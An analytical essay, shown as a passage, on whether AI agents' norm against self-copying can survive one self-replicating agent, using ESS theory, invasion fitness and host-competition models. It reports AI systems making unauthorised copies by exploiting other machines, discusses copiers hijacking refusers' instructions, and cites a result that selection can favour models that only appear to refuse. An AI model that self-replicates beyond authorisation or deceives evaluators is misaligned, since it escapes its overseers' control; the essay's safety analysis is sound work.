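# Whether a norm against self-copying can survive the first self-replicating AI agent

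## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer through actions such as running commands, editing files and calling other services. A non-replication norm is a disposition, shared among such agents, not to copy themselves. According to an argument from evolutionary biology, no such norm can last, because only agents that break it can leave successors, and they may leave a great many.

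Suppose a million agents all follow the norm, and one that copies itself joins them. Suppose also that it and all its descendants each make one copy a week, that nothing removes them, and that a machine is always available to run each new copy. After twenty weeks, there are 1,048,576 agents that copy themselves. The original million still follow the norm as strictly as before, but they are now a minority.

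### Terms

A refuser is an agent that follows the norm and never copies itself. A copier, or replicator, is an agent that makes copies of itself that inherit the tendency to copy. An agent whose copies never copy themselves does not start a chain of copying. A host is a machine, or a share of computing capacity, on which a copy can run.

How complete a copy has to be depends on the purpose. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on risk tests for advanced models, counts an agent as self-replicating only if it deploys a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. The replica must include the model weights (the learned numbers that determine what the model does), the application code around them and the software environment in which both run. An agent that opens a second session with the same model provider does not meet this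 standard, but the second session would be enough for the evolutionary argument if it went on to open a third.

Heredity is the resemblance of offspring to parents, whatever carries it. In software, the carrier can be a model's weights or text such as instructions and working notes. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent with permission to copy itself so that it can split a large job among the copies. Each new copy starts with its parent's instructions and working notes and is free to rewrite both. Agents connected by descent form a lineage. A tendency to copy passes on unchanged if it is in the weights, because the file is copied exactly, but if it comes from a sentence in the working notes, it lasts only as long as each copy leaves that sentence alone.

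Inexact copying can still pass traits down. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built a small language model, with about 1.2 million parameters, that had memorised a short program. When prompted, the model wrote out the program, and running it trained the next model. Hintze sampled 20 offspring programs in each of three generations, and 14, 15 and 14 of them were exact copies. Every error in the others was fatal, because the text was nearly all code and almost any change broke it. Hintze then added comments to the program, which the computer ignores, and a harmless error survived. The word "ever" had become "evs." in one model's program. All 20 offspring of that model carried the change, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those offspring.

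Copying a weight file is exact, and Hintze concludes that a model which replicates this way cannot evolve, because its descendants never vary. This does not protect the norm, because a model that copies itself can outnumber those that refuse without improving. Its descendants only have to keep copying themselves, and exact copying guarantees that they will. A lineage of perfect copies cannot produce a variant that evades countermeasures, but that matters only once somebody takes some.

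Selection is the change in a population's make-up that occurs when some inherited types leave more successors than others, even if nobody intends it. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. A single agent that copies itself while the others refuse is an ecosystem case, because it spreads by copying, whether or not any developer would have chosen it.

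The last term is the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, which the biologist John Maynard Smith and the population geneticist George Price introduced in the early 1970s. A strategy is an ESS if no rare alternative can displace it by selection once almost everyone follows it. In these terms, the argument is that refusing to copy is not an ESS.

### From birth control to a general rule

The reasoning is older than AI agents. Charles Galton Darwin, a theoretical physicist and grandson of the naturalist (*Million-Year Prophecy*, Time), applied it to contraception in his book *The Next Million Years*. He restated it in *Comments on General Osborn's Address* (Darwin, 1953), a reply to a critic who expected voluntary family planning to keep human numbers in check. Darwin imagined that chemists had discovered a contraceptive pill cheap enough for all mankind. People who were willing to use it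 would tend to have smaller families than people who weren't. Any religious creed that forbade the pill would therefore gain followers, because its members would have the largest families and most children adopt their parents' creed.

Darwin added a second route, through instinct. The sexual drive had been enough to produce children until contraception separated sex from having them. Who left descendants would then depend on the direct wish for children, which varies greatly between people, and each generation would contain more people who felt it strongly. Darwin called this a "thermodynamic" argument, meaning one based on general principle rather than experience, and he expected it to apply only over thousands of years. He said the argument "falls to the ground" if contraception turns out not to limit families, as seemed to be the case in the United States at the time.

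The reply appeared in the *Eugenics Review* and raises the possibility of forcing the pill on people whom Darwin called "feeble-minded". The selection argument requires only differences in family size and some resemblance between parents and children, so it does not depend on that proposal.

Darwin returned to the subject in *Can Man Control His Numbers?* (Darwin, 1960), a paper for the centennial of *On the Origin of Species*, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin took it up in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968). Under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", Hardin quotes Darwin's forecast that a variety of human he named *Homo contracipiens* would die out and *Homo progenitivus* would take its place. Hardin himself argues that people vary in how they respond to an appeal to have fewer children. Those who respond less have more children, so their children make up a larger part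 of the next generation, and the difference grows with each generation.

Hardin's argument requires conscience to be hereditary, "but hereditary only in the most general formal sense". He wrote that the outcome is the same whether parents transmit the attitude through their germ cells or by teaching. Without this step, the argument could hardly apply to software, which has no genes but does have weights, prompts and notes. Hardin also extended the claim from population to every commons, meaning a resource open to all, where each user gets the whole gain from using more while everyone shares the harm. An appeal to conscience there rewards the people who ignore it. Spare computing capacity is a commons in this sense wherever any program that gets in can use it.

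The human case does not yet support this argument very firmly. The economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page quantified the idea by combining United Nations population projections with the inheritance of fertility. The Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* found their result highly plausible but not proof, because it relies on strong assumptions throughout. Darwin's forecast concerned small differences in family size that add up over hundreds of generations, too long for anyone to have observed. The AI version starts from a much larger difference, since an agent that refuses to copy itself leaves no copies at all, and the copiers in the example above needed twenty doublings.

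Hardin later gave the argument a purer form in *Discriminating Altruisms* (Hardin, 1982), an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*. He imagined being God and creating a species in which every individual puts the interests of others before its own. God could make such a species, but Hardin adds one empirical fact, that random mutations are inevitable, and concludes that "not even God can make altruism persist". Sooner or later a slightly less altruistic mutant appears. It benefits more from the others' behaviour than they benefit from one another's, and if that benefit turns into greater fertility, its descendants replace theirs, however altruistic the population was at the start.

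### The five premises

Carried over to AI agents, the argument needs five premises.

1. Refusal leaves no heirs: a refuser makes no further refusers.
2. Copies inherit the tendency to copy.
3. Refusers do not affect copiers' growth. Their refusal is passive, which means that they do nothing to change how fast copiers multiply or how fast anything removes them.
4. One copier is enough to start a lasting line.
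5. Given enough agents and enough time, a copier will appear.

If all five hold, making the norm last requires prevention that is nearly perfect, because a single failure is enough to end the norm, and permanent, because ten years without a copier leave the refusers no better protected than they were on the first day. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue separately for a similar requirement, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* summarizes as "absolute and complete" human control of AI reproduction.

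The analogy with Hardin's altruists is weakest at premise 5. Mutations arise when his altruists breed, but refusers have no offspring that a copying error could turn into copiers. Stored weights don't change on their own either, so the first copier has to come from somewhere else. A developer may release a new model with different dispositions, a user may retrain an old one, a running agent may rewrite its own instructions, or, in a scenario that Cadotte considers, somebody may release self-replicating agents on purpose. These sources may well be as persistent as mutation, but that is a claim about people and engineering, and the inevitability of mutation in living things doesn't support it.

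People already disagree about how near such an event is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of AI systems would be a grave threat, but thinks that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry overstate how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they answer that AI systems have already replicated without an explicit prompt to do so, and have made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They grant that evolution did not produce these abilities. The origin of the abilities hardly matters for premise 5, but what those systems did falls short of premise 4, because a system can copy itself in a test without starting a lineage that lasts. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, put the safety question as "Can this system become a lineage?" An agent that starts ten helpers, all of which stop when the task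 is done, has made copies without starting a lineage.

Premises 1 to 3 together imply that a rare copier outgrows an established population of refusers, and the next section works through the mathematics of that claim. Developers can keep making refusers whatever the refusers themselves do, which challenges premise 1 and has no close parallel in Darwin's families. "When refusers are replaced from outside" covers this challenge. "Whether one replicator is enough" examines premise 4, and "How reliable prevention must be, and for how long" examines premise 5 along with the demand for near-perfect, permanent prevention.

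That leaves premise 3, which Hardin would not have accepted for people, since he argued against restraint that relies on conscience alone and his remedy was coercion that the people affected agree on among themselves. The two sections on enforcement, "Refusing to host, reporting and removing copies" and "How enforcement fails, and whether enforcers should copy", cover what happens when refusers do more than refuse.

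### Outnumbering and displacing

People discussing this argument tend to conflate two conclusions. The first is that copiers come to outnumber refusers. The second is that copiers displace refusers, leaving few or none.

Suppose there are four million hosts and the million refusers occupy one each. The copier's line doubles weekly on the other three million. It outnumbers the refusers in the twentieth week and runs out of free hosts in the twenty-second. By then three quarters of all agents are copiers, but all the original refusers are still running. They disappear only if they lose their hosts. Suppose 1 per cent of those hosts fall vacant each month, as projects end and contracts lapse, and a copier moves into each before anyone installs a new refuser. Half the refusers are then gone in a little under six years. The decline is faster if copiers can evict refusers, and it may not happen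 at all if the refusers' owners keep their machines secure and continue paying for them.

Darwin forecast displacement, which in his case could happen without anyone forcing it, because people die and a line that has too few children to replace itself eventually disappears. A refuser, by contrast, has no fixed lifespan, and its owner can restart it from a stored file. Hardin's thought experiment included conflict, with the egoist flourishing "at the expense of the altruists". Even so, he allowed that the altruists might survive as rare variants in what geneticists call a balanced polymorphism, a lasting mixture of types.

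The argument for displacement therefore needs a sixth premise, that hosts are scarce and copiers win them from refusers or from whoever would install new refusers. Scarcity is a fair assumption in the long run, because a line that keeps doubling will exhaust any finite stock of machines. It is much less certain that copiers would win occupied machines, since that depends on security and on who pays. Three million copiers on otherwise idle machines could do a great deal of harm without displacing a single refuser, so a developer who wants the norm for safety has reason to worry about outnumbering alone. Displacement matters for the question of whether refusers will still exist in a century.

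## Why refusing to copy fails the invasion test

Biologists test whether a strategy is evolutionarily stable (an ESS) by imagining that one individual with a different strategy joins the population, then working out whether its lineage grows or shrinks. Refusing to copy fails this test in an unusual way, because Maynard Smith and Price devised the test for organisms that breed.

### The two ESS conditions

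Maynard Smith and Price wanted to explain why animals with dangerous weapons so often settle their disputes by ritual. In *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, Maynard Smith (1974) looked at what each individual stands to gain, whereas the common explanation was that dangerous fighting would harm the species. In a population of retaliators, animals fight by ritual but escalate whenever their opponent does. Their restraint lasts because a mutant that escalates too readily suffers serious injury more often than the others, which usually avoid it.

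A payoff in these games is a contribution to reproductive success, which puts food, injury and lost time on one scale. Write E(X, Y) for the payoff that an individual with strategy X expects against strategy Y. Strategy S is an ESS if, for every alternative T, one of these conditions holds:

- the strict condition: E(S, S) > E(T, S)
- the tie-break condition: E(S, S) = E(T, S) and E(S, T) > E(T, T)

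While T is rare, almost every opponent is an S, so payoffs against S determine whether T can spread. If S and T do equally well against S, T may become more common by chance until its followers start to meet each other. In that case, S resists invasion only if it does better against T than T does.

Let S be refusing and T be copying, with payoffs measured in copies made per week. A refuser makes no copies, so E(refuser, refuser) and E(refuser, copier) are both zero. A copier that finds one free host a week scores 1 against either type. The strict condition fails because 0 is not greater than 1, and the tie-break condition does not apply because there is no tie. Refusing would fail even against a copier that made one copy in a hundred years, because that copier's payoff would still be above zero.

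Counting only offspring, however, would mean that refusal could never be an ESS, even against a copier that always fails. If copiers could never find a host, they would score zero too. The tie-break condition would then require 0 > E(copier, copier), which is impossible because no agent can have fewer than zero offspring. The count is flawed because it leaves out survival. An agent that runs for twenty years without offspring stays in the population far longer than a copier that somebody deletes within the hour. A fair comparison has to include losses as well as births, as the growth rates further down do.

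### A strategy that does not breed

Strategies that fail the ESS test usually fail less completely than refusal does. Maynard Smith's main example is a display contest, in which two animals face each other until one gives up. The winner gains a prize, and both lose fitness for the time they spend. Suppose every animal in the population is prepared to continue for the same fixed time. A mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every contest and loses no more fitness than its opponent, so no fixed time is an ESS. But if the fixed time is so long that each animal loses more than half the value of the prize, the residents, who win half their contests, have a net loss on average. A mutant that gives up immediately then does better than they do, because it loses nothing.

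Whether giving up immediately is a good strategy therefore depends on the population. Maynard Smith found that the evolutionarily stable strategy for this contest is a mixture of short and long persistence times. Each does equally well against the mixture, so selection does not eliminate animals that quit early.

A refuser scores zero among refusers, among copiers and in any mixture of the two, so no proportion of refusers would let the two types leave equal numbers of offspring. ESS analysis assumes that both types breed true, meaning that each produces more of its own kind, and compares how fast they do so. Refusers produce no offspring, so the norm falls outside that comparison rather than losing it.

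Making refusers more efficient would not rescue the norm. A losing strategy can often recover if its followers become a little more efficient, because more efficient parents have more young, but a refuser that does its work twice as well still has no successors. Selection also cannot build up better defences among refusers over time. Some may run on well-secured machines and outlast the rest, so the survivors will be more secure on average than the original population. But selection can only pick out the best of the existing refusers, because none of them passes its advantages on to a new generation that could improve on them.

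ESS analysis tests only whether selection would preserve a strategy. The norm fails this test, but every agent and every owner might still be better off if no agent copied itself.

### Invasion fitness

Metz, Nisbet and Geritz (1992), in *How Should We Define 'Fitness' for General Ecological Scenarios?*, combine births and losses into a single number, invasion fitness. It is the long-run growth rate of a rare newcomer in the conditions that the established population creates. The newcomer's line can grow if this rate is positive and dies out if it is negative.

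For copiers in steady conditions the calculation is short. Let each copier make successful copies at rate b, and let anything that ends copiers (crashes, unpaid bills, a system administrator) remove them at rate d. If C is the number of copiers, then

dC/dt = (b − d)C, which gives C(t) = C(0) × e^((b − d)t).

Invasion fitness is b − d, so copiers increase whenever b exceeds d. A copier lasts 1/d on average and makes b/d copies in that time. This ratio is the reproduction number R, so b exceeds d exactly when R exceeds 1.

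The number of refusers appears nowhere in the equation. That is what passive refusal means in mathematical terms: refusers change neither b nor d, so a billion of them hold copiers back no more than ten would. Their number affects only how long copiers need to overtake them. Starting from one copier and N refusers, that time is

t = ln(N) / (b − d).

A line that doubles every week has b − d = ln 2, or about 0.693 per week. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8, and dividing that by 0.693 gives 19.9 weeks, which agrees with the twenty doublings in the opening example. With a billion refusers, a thousand times as many, the crossing comes at 29.9 weeks, ten weeks later.

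Removal has a much larger effect. Keep b at 0.693 and raise d from zero to 0.6. The copiers then need about seven and a half weeks to double, and nearly three years to pass a million refusers. Raise d a little further, to 0.7, and the line shrinks until it disappears. (A first copier can also vanish by bad luck when b exceeds d, which "Whether one replicator is enough" covers.)

Real conditions vary, and Metz and colleagues' definition of invasion fitness accounts for this by averaging the logarithm of growth over time. This can reverse the answer an ordinary average gives. Suppose a line of copiers repeatedly doubles in one week and loses 60 per cent of its members in the next. The average weekly factor is (2 + 0.4) / 2 = 1.2, which suggests growth. But over each fortnight the line multiplies by 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, so it loses a fifth of its members and eventually dies out. Copiers that multiply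 quickly between occasional purges may therefore have negative invasion fitness, even if they increase in most weeks.

Refusers are an unusual established population in the same framework. Metz and colleagues note that in any acceptable population model, an established type has a long-run growth rate of exactly zero, because its births balance its deaths. Refusers have no births, so unless somebody outside the population keeps making more, their growth rate is zero if nothing ever removes them and negative otherwise, whether or not a copier exists. *Fitness* (Metz, 2006) lists clonal reproduction among the conditions for defining a general invasion fitness. An agent that copies its own weight file fits that condition well, so the measure suits copiers, but refusers do not reproduce at all.

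### What displacement requires

Positive invasion fitness shows that copiers can increase. Whether refusers then disappear depends on how they fare once most agents are copiers. For ordinary organisms, Metz and colleagues state that, outside very contrived cases, a newcomer replaces the established type if the newcomer grows in number when rare and the established type declines when rare. If nothing removes refusers, their growth rate is zero however many copiers surround them, so this rule does not predict that copiers will replace them.

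Competition for the same hosts changes this. Suppose that there are K hosts, that N of them run refusers, and that a copier tries machines at random and fails whenever it picks an occupied one. The copiers' equation becomes

dC/dt = bC(1 − (N + C)/K) − dC.

The earlier example has four million hosts and one million refusers, with b = 1 and d = 0.1 per week. While copiers are rare, three quarters of the hosts are free, so the number of copiers grows at a rate of 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 per week. Growth slows as the hosts fill up and stops when copiers occupy 2.6 million hosts, which brings the total occupied by copiers and refusers to 3.6 million.

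From there the refusers lose ground only if copiers fill the hosts they vacate, as in the earlier example, or evict them. Eviction could be faster. If each of the 2.6 million copiers captured a refuser's machine once in ten years, refusers would lose 260,000 machines a year, and all one million refusers would be gone in under four years.

The equation also allows an exception to the argument's third premise, that refusers do not affect copiers' growth. If refusers occupied 3.7 million of the four million hosts, a rare copier would succeed in only 7.5 per cent of its attempts, and its growth rate would be 0.075 − 0.1, which is negative. Refusers would unintentionally keep copiers out by taking up room. This protection is fragile because it requires more than nine tenths of all usable machines to be full in this example, and it ends when somebody builds another large data centre.

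### Restraint that does evolve

A biologist might object that if organisms that hold back from reproducing always lose to those that don't, no organism should ever hold back, yet there is good evidence that some do.

The zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards made the best-known case for such restraint in his 1962 book *Animal Dispersion in Relation to Social Behaviour*. He argued that animals use social behaviour to gauge how crowded they are, and that they breed less when their numbers threaten to outrun the food supply. Groups that did this would survive, while groups that bred without restraint would exhaust their food and die out. But within a restrained group, an animal that ignores the signs of crowding has more young than its neighbours and still benefits from their restraint.

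Maynard Smith modelled the idea in 1964 using imaginary mice that live in haystacks. One fertilised female founds each colony, her descendants breed there for some generations, and then the mice leave, mate and look for new haystacks. Some mice are timid and some aggressive. Aggressive mice take over any haystack they share with timid ones, but more mice leave a haystack where all are timid. Timidity can therefore spread if enough colonies contain no aggressive mice.

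That is a demanding condition. In a simplified version of the model, one aggressive founder is enough to turn a whole colony aggressive. If half of all mice are timid, only a quarter of haystacks have two timid founders, and each of those must send out more than three times as many mice as an aggressive haystack for timidity to spread. If one mouse in ten is timid, each must send out more than eleven times as many. Group selection, meaning selection through the differing success of whole groups, can work in such a model, but a restrained type has great difficulty spreading when it is rare. Most biologists came to regard group selection as possible in theory but unlikely in nature.

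Later models made reproductive restraint look less unlikely by replacing the fixed groups with organisms on a map. Werfel and Bar-Yam (2004), in *The evolution of reproductive restraint through social communication*, simulated predators or parasites that lived off a local resource and spread to neighbouring sites. An individual surrounded by others, with no room to reproduce, sent out a signal. The response to the signal was left to evolve, and under a wide range of conditions individuals that received it evolved to reproduce less, although they were not crowded themselves. Selfish types that the researchers added to a restrained population always died out eventually, because their offspring were also selfish and stayed nearby, so each cluster used up the resource around it.

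Experiments with microbes have found the same thing. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew the bacterium *Escherichia coli* with T4, a virus that infects it, in a large network of small, separate cultures, and varied how the virus moved between them. "Rapacious" viruses displaced "prudent" ones when both infected the same bacteria, but prudent viruses were more productive on their own. Prudent viruses came to dominate when the virus could move only between nearby cultures, while rapacious ones evolved when it could move between any two. *Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) traced the difference to mutations in a single gene region, rI. These mutations were more common under unrestricted migration and were enough to make a virus more competitive and less productive.

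Nahum, Harding and Kerr, in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, repeated the comparison with three strains of *E. coli* and no virus. One strain makes a poison, one is sensitive to it and one is resistant. The producer kills the sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrows the resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrows the producer. A resistant strain that grows too fast therefore harms itself, because it drives out the producer that was keeping the sensitive strain away. The researchers grew the bacteria in 96-well plates, diluted each well every twelve hours, and allowed migration either between neighbouring wells or between any wells. They also grew the resistant strain alone. They then took eight resistant samples from each of five replicates per treatment and tested how well they competed against their common ancestor. The least competitive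 samples came from the full community with local migration, and the difference between treatments was unlikely to be chance (P = 0.0036).

When Nahum and colleagues ran a simulation that shuffled the positions of the wells holding only resistant cells, the resistant strain evolved faster growth. This helped show that restraint depended on fast growers staying where they were and being harmed by their own fast growth.

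Most theory supports this. *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, a review of predictions and tests, reports a consensus that parasites evolve to be milder where movement is restricted, because harsh ones soon run out of uninfected hosts nearby. *Fast-killing parasites can be favoured in spatially structured populations* reports an exception from an experiment with another virus. Its faster-killing forms did better inside a shared host cell but were worse at reaching new cells.

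Restraint can evolve and an early lead can be lost, so the argument against the norm should not assume otherwise. *Theory and associated phenomenology for intrinsic mortality arising from natural selection* (Werfel, Ingber and Bar-Yam, 2017) presents spatial models in which longer-lived variants can out-reproduce shorter-lived ones for many generations and still lose in the long run. Copiers that overtake a million refusers in week twenty might likewise exhaust their resources and collapse.

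### Why total refusal has no such route

The restrained organisms in these studies all reproduce. Prudent viruses still infect bacteria and burst out of them. Werfel and Bar-Yam's creatures hold back only when they receive the signal, and as they evolved this response, they also evolved to reproduce faster without the signal. In *Emergent multilevel selection in a simple spatial model* (Hermsen 2022), altruists spontaneously form colonies that reproduce by splitting in two. Defectors eventually ruin every colony, so altruism persists only if colonies produce daughter colonies first. A later analysis of the model, *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations*, states that altruism lowers an individual's reproduction rate and that offspring inherit the trait. Both features are necessary, and an individual whose rate fell to zero would have no offspring to inherit the trait.

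Group selection can favor slow reproduction, but it can't favor a complete refusal to reproduce. A group's success is the number of new groups it starts each month multiplied by the number of months it lasts. Suppose a group of unrestrained breeders starts two new groups a month but uses up its food in four months, leaving eight daughter groups. A group of restrained breeders starts only one a month but lasts a year, leaving twelve. A group that refuses to reproduce starts none, so its success is zero however long it lasts.

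Refusers also fail to spread when copiers destroy themselves. In the virus experiment, restraint gained ground because prudent viruses from a neighbouring culture could move into the space that a rapacious strain had emptied. If copiers overloaded a data centre so badly that its owner wiped every machine, refusers elsewhere would survive and might end up as the only agents running, but they would not move into the empty machines. The next copier would meet the same passive population, with more free hosts to fill.

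A weaker norm, which let agents copy themselves slowly or only when there was plenty of room, could compete because its followers would still reproduce, but it is doubtful that it could win among software agents. Local restraint is an advantage when descendants stay near their parents, and a program with the right credentials can reach a machine on another continent about as easily as one in the next rack. Firewalls and separate accounts divide the network into something like patches, but copiers have a strong incentive to get around them, and the virus experiments suggest that free movement favours the less restrained type.

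Most worker ants never reproduce, but sterile workers have persisted for a very long time because queens, which do reproduce, keep making them. Agents that refuse to copy themselves could persist in the same way if somebody kept building them.

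## When refusers are replaced from outside

An AI agent that refuses to copy itself usually does so because a developer trained its model that way, and the developer can train more like it. The norm can therefore last as long as developers keep supplying refusers. Whether it also holds back the agents that do copy themselves depends on how quickly developers add new refusers.

### Ants, monks and developers

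An ant queen carries much the same genes as her sterile workers, and whether a larva becomes a worker or a queen usually depends on how the colony raises it. Workers feed the queen's brood, including the young queens and males that will carry those genes into new colonies. Inclusive fitness theory, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed in the 1960s, explains the workers' sacrifice by its benefit to relatives who share their DNA. According to Discover's *The Cooperation Instinct*, the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and two colleagues called its mathematics useless and argued that ordinary natural selection explains such cooperation better. On either view, new workers come from a breeding queen, and a colony that loses her without a successor dwindles. Workers that breed can also undermine this arrangement. Some honeybee workers lay their own eggs, most of which other workers eat,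 and a self-copying line of Cape honeybee workers can take over a colony.

Celibate religious orders survive by recruiting people born outside them. Benedictine monasteries have lasted about 1,500 years this way, teaching celibacy to each new generation of monks through a written rule and years of instruction. Darwin's argument about contraception doesn't apply to them, because it concerns creeds that grow mainly through their members' children. Recruitment can still fail. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect that grew by winning converts and taking in orphans, had several thousand American members in the mid-nineteenth century and have only a handful today.

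New AI agents learn to refuse self-copying through the developer's training data, written policies and pre-release tests, not from agents already running. A developer with those materials could therefore produce more refusers even if every existing one vanished. An ant colony that lost its queen and all her brood could not replace its workers. The developer would stop producing refusers if it went bankrupt, dropped refusal from the next model's training, or found that customers preferred agents that multiply when there is work to do.

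In that last case, the evolutionary argument applies to the companies that make agents rather than to the agents themselves. Worker ants help raise the queens that will produce more workers, but refusing agents help produce more refusers only if they earn money for developers who want refusal. If agents that copy themselves freely earn more, developers who supply refusers will lose business to those who don't, unless the law or customers' caution prevents it. The norm then needs support from people, who can at least make agreements and enforce them.

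Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models a related situation, in which AI systems design their successors but people decide which of them receive computing resources, and so which lineages expand. Harris finds that if deceiving the human evaluators makes a system more likely to be chosen, selection favours deception as well as real capability. A developer who keeps whichever models appear to refuse could therefore, over many rounds, end up supplying models that only appear to refuse. Harris suggests basing the choice on objective performance instead of human judgment, but refusal is hard to score that way, since a test can show only that a model did not copy itself during the test.

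### How much supply keeps copiers out

A simple model shows how fast the supply has to be. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its rates for real agents.

Let F be the fraction of hosts that are free and S the fraction that run refusers. Operators install a refuser on each free host at rate m, and each refuser leaves at rate e, because a project ends or a contract lapses. Then

dS/dt = mF − eS.

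Before any copier appears, every host is either free or running a refuser, so F + S = 1. The population settles when arrivals equal departures, which gives

F = e/(e + m) and S = m/(e + m).

Now add one copier that can use only free hosts. With every host free, it would make R0 successful copies before something removed it. With only a fraction F free, it makes R0 × F, so copiers can spread only if

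R0 × e/(e + m) > 1.

Refusers therefore keep copiers out if they occupy at least 1 − 1/R0 of the hosts. When R0 is 3, that is two thirds. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate what share of a population must be immune to stop an infection from spreading. A host that runs a refuser corresponds to an immune person.

The condition is equivalent to m ≥ (R0 − 1)e. Suppose the average refuser stays on its host for 100 weeks. If R0 is 3, operators must fill a free host within 50 weeks on average. If R0 is 10, they have about 11 weeks, and refusers must occupy nine tenths of the hosts.

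A supply that is too slow to keep copiers out still changes the outcome. If R0 is 3 and m equals e, refusers occupy half the hosts when the first copier arrives. Each early copier makes 1.5 copies, and copiers spread until only a third of the hosts are free and each copier just replaces itself. Refusers and copiers then hold a third of the hosts each. With a slightly faster supply, copiers would persist as a minority of agents. With R0 at 10 and the same supply as in the first case, copiers end up with 80 per cent of the hosts and refusers with 10 per cent. Refusers persist because operators continue to place them on some of the free hosts. Outside supply is therefore much better at preventing refusers from being displaced entirely than at preventing copiers from becoming the majority.

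All of this assumes that copiers cannot evict refusers. If one in ten attempts to take over an occupied host succeeds, then with refusers on two thirds of the hosts and R0 at 3, each copier makes 3 × (1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3) = 1.2 copies, and their number grows. If more than a third of such attempts succeed, copiers can spread even when refusers occupy every host. A copier can also evict a refuser without deleting it, by rewriting its instructions so that it starts copying.

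The model also assumes that refusers and copiers use the same machines, which is doubtful. Companies install their agents on rented servers with passwords and monitoring, while a copier looks for machines that nobody is watching. A refuser takes no space from copiers if it runs on a machine they could not have entered, so even a very large number of refusers in well-run data centres might leave just as many vulnerable machines open to copiers.

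New data centres weaken the refusers' protection. In the first example (R0 of 3, with a stay of 100 weeks and a wait of 50), operators were just keeping up. If the number of hosts doubles every year and new hosts start out free, the refusers' share in the model would fall from 67 to 46 per cent. A copier would then make 1.6 copies on average, which is enough to spread. If the supply of refusers stops altogether, protection declines at the rate refusers leave. A population that occupies 80 per cent of hosts and loses 1 per cent of its members a week falls below two-thirds of hosts in about 18 weeks.

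### Supplied molecules and the first replicators

Research on the origin of life has studied the same contest in detail. Before any molecule could copy itself, chemical reactions were already producing molecules. Like the refusers, these molecules were made by something else. In *Prevolutionary dynamics and the origin of evolution*, Nowak and Ohtsuki (2008) called this stage "prelife" and asked what happens when some of the molecules begin to replicate.

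The version that Chen and Nowak review in *From Prelife to Life* (2012) represents molecules as strings of 0s and 1s that grow by one unit at a time at one end. The string 0100, for example, can form only by way of 0, 01 and 010. If x_i is the abundance of string i and x_i′ that of the string one unit shorter from which it forms, then

dx_i/dt = a_i x_i′ − (d + a_i0 + a_i1) x_i.

The first term is the supply of string i. The second is its loss, either through decay at rate d or through growth into one of two longer strings. The supply term does not contain x_i, so existing copies of a string do not help produce new ones, and a string that vanished would form again. Every string persists, although long ones are exponentially rarer than short ones. Even large differences in reaction rates do not eliminate any string, though they make some more common than others.

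Replication adds one term to the right-hand side:

x_i (r f_i − φ).

Here r is the overall rate of replication, f_i is how well string i replicates relative to others, and φ is an extra removal rate that applies to every string and adjusts to keep the total population constant. In Chen and Nowak's example, only strings of three, four or five units can replicate. When r is small, the population looks almost exactly like prelife. When r passes a threshold, the best replicator, which is five units long in their simulation, takes over. The threshold is low in this example, since replication has to raise the production rate only about fourfold over formation without copying.

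A second simulation is closer to the case of refusers and copiers. Type A molecules decay twice as fast as type B, but A strings of six to ten units can replicate and no B string can. At low replication rates both types persist, and B is more common because of its durability, which is also the refusers' main advantage. Past a critical rate, A takes over almost completely.

This result is harsher than that of the host model, in which refusers always kept a share, because φ, the crowding term in the prelife equations, removes all molecules at the same rate, however they formed. A data centre would work like this if its operator dealt with overload by shutting down agents at random. Suppose that operators install refusers on 2 per cent of all hosts each week and copiers grow at 0.693 a week, which doubles them weekly, as in the earlier examples. To balance the copiers' growth, random shutdowns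 must remove agents at a rate of 69.3 per cent a week, and this applies to refusers too. Refusers therefore settle at 0.02/0.693, or about 3 per cent of the population. They would keep copiers out only if operators supplied them at least as fast as copiers grow. An operator who can tell the two types apart could change the outcome entirely by shutting down only copiers, but the operator would then be enforcing the norm.

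A molecule gains little from replicating badly. In *Originator dynamics*, Manapat, Ohtsuki and colleagues (2009) found in a simplified model that a string cannot overtake its own precursor unless it replicates faster than it decays, and that selection can act against replication as well as for it. In *The basic reproductive ratio of life*, Manapat, Chen and Nowak (2010) expressed a similar threshold as a reproduction number and compared replication to an infection that spreads through prelife. In their simulations, strings of 30 units with a reproduction number of 0.5 became rarer than without replication, because many were stuck in double strands that could not be copied. At a reproduction number of 5, they became almost ten times as common.

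Manapat and colleagues also describe an exception they call "subcritical life". When strings of many lengths could replicate, the longest became abundant even though no length had a reproduction number above 1. Each length replicated a little, and ordinary growth turned the extra short strings into longer ones. In one run, with lengths from 20 to 30 replicating, the abundance of the longest strings rose most steeply when their reproduction number was only 0.23.

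Copiers can also be supplied from outside. A reproduction number below 1 ends each line of copiers, but there will still be copiers as long as people keep making them. If each copier makes 0.8 successful copies on average, a line that starts with one copier dies out after about five members, counting the first. But if somebody releases a new copier every day, there will always be some running, about five times as many as the releases alone would sustain.

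### Copiers that slow themselves down

The takeover in these models depends on exponential growth, in which each new copy adds as much to the growth rate as the last. When replicators grow more slowly than exponentially, as some molecules do, several types can persist together.

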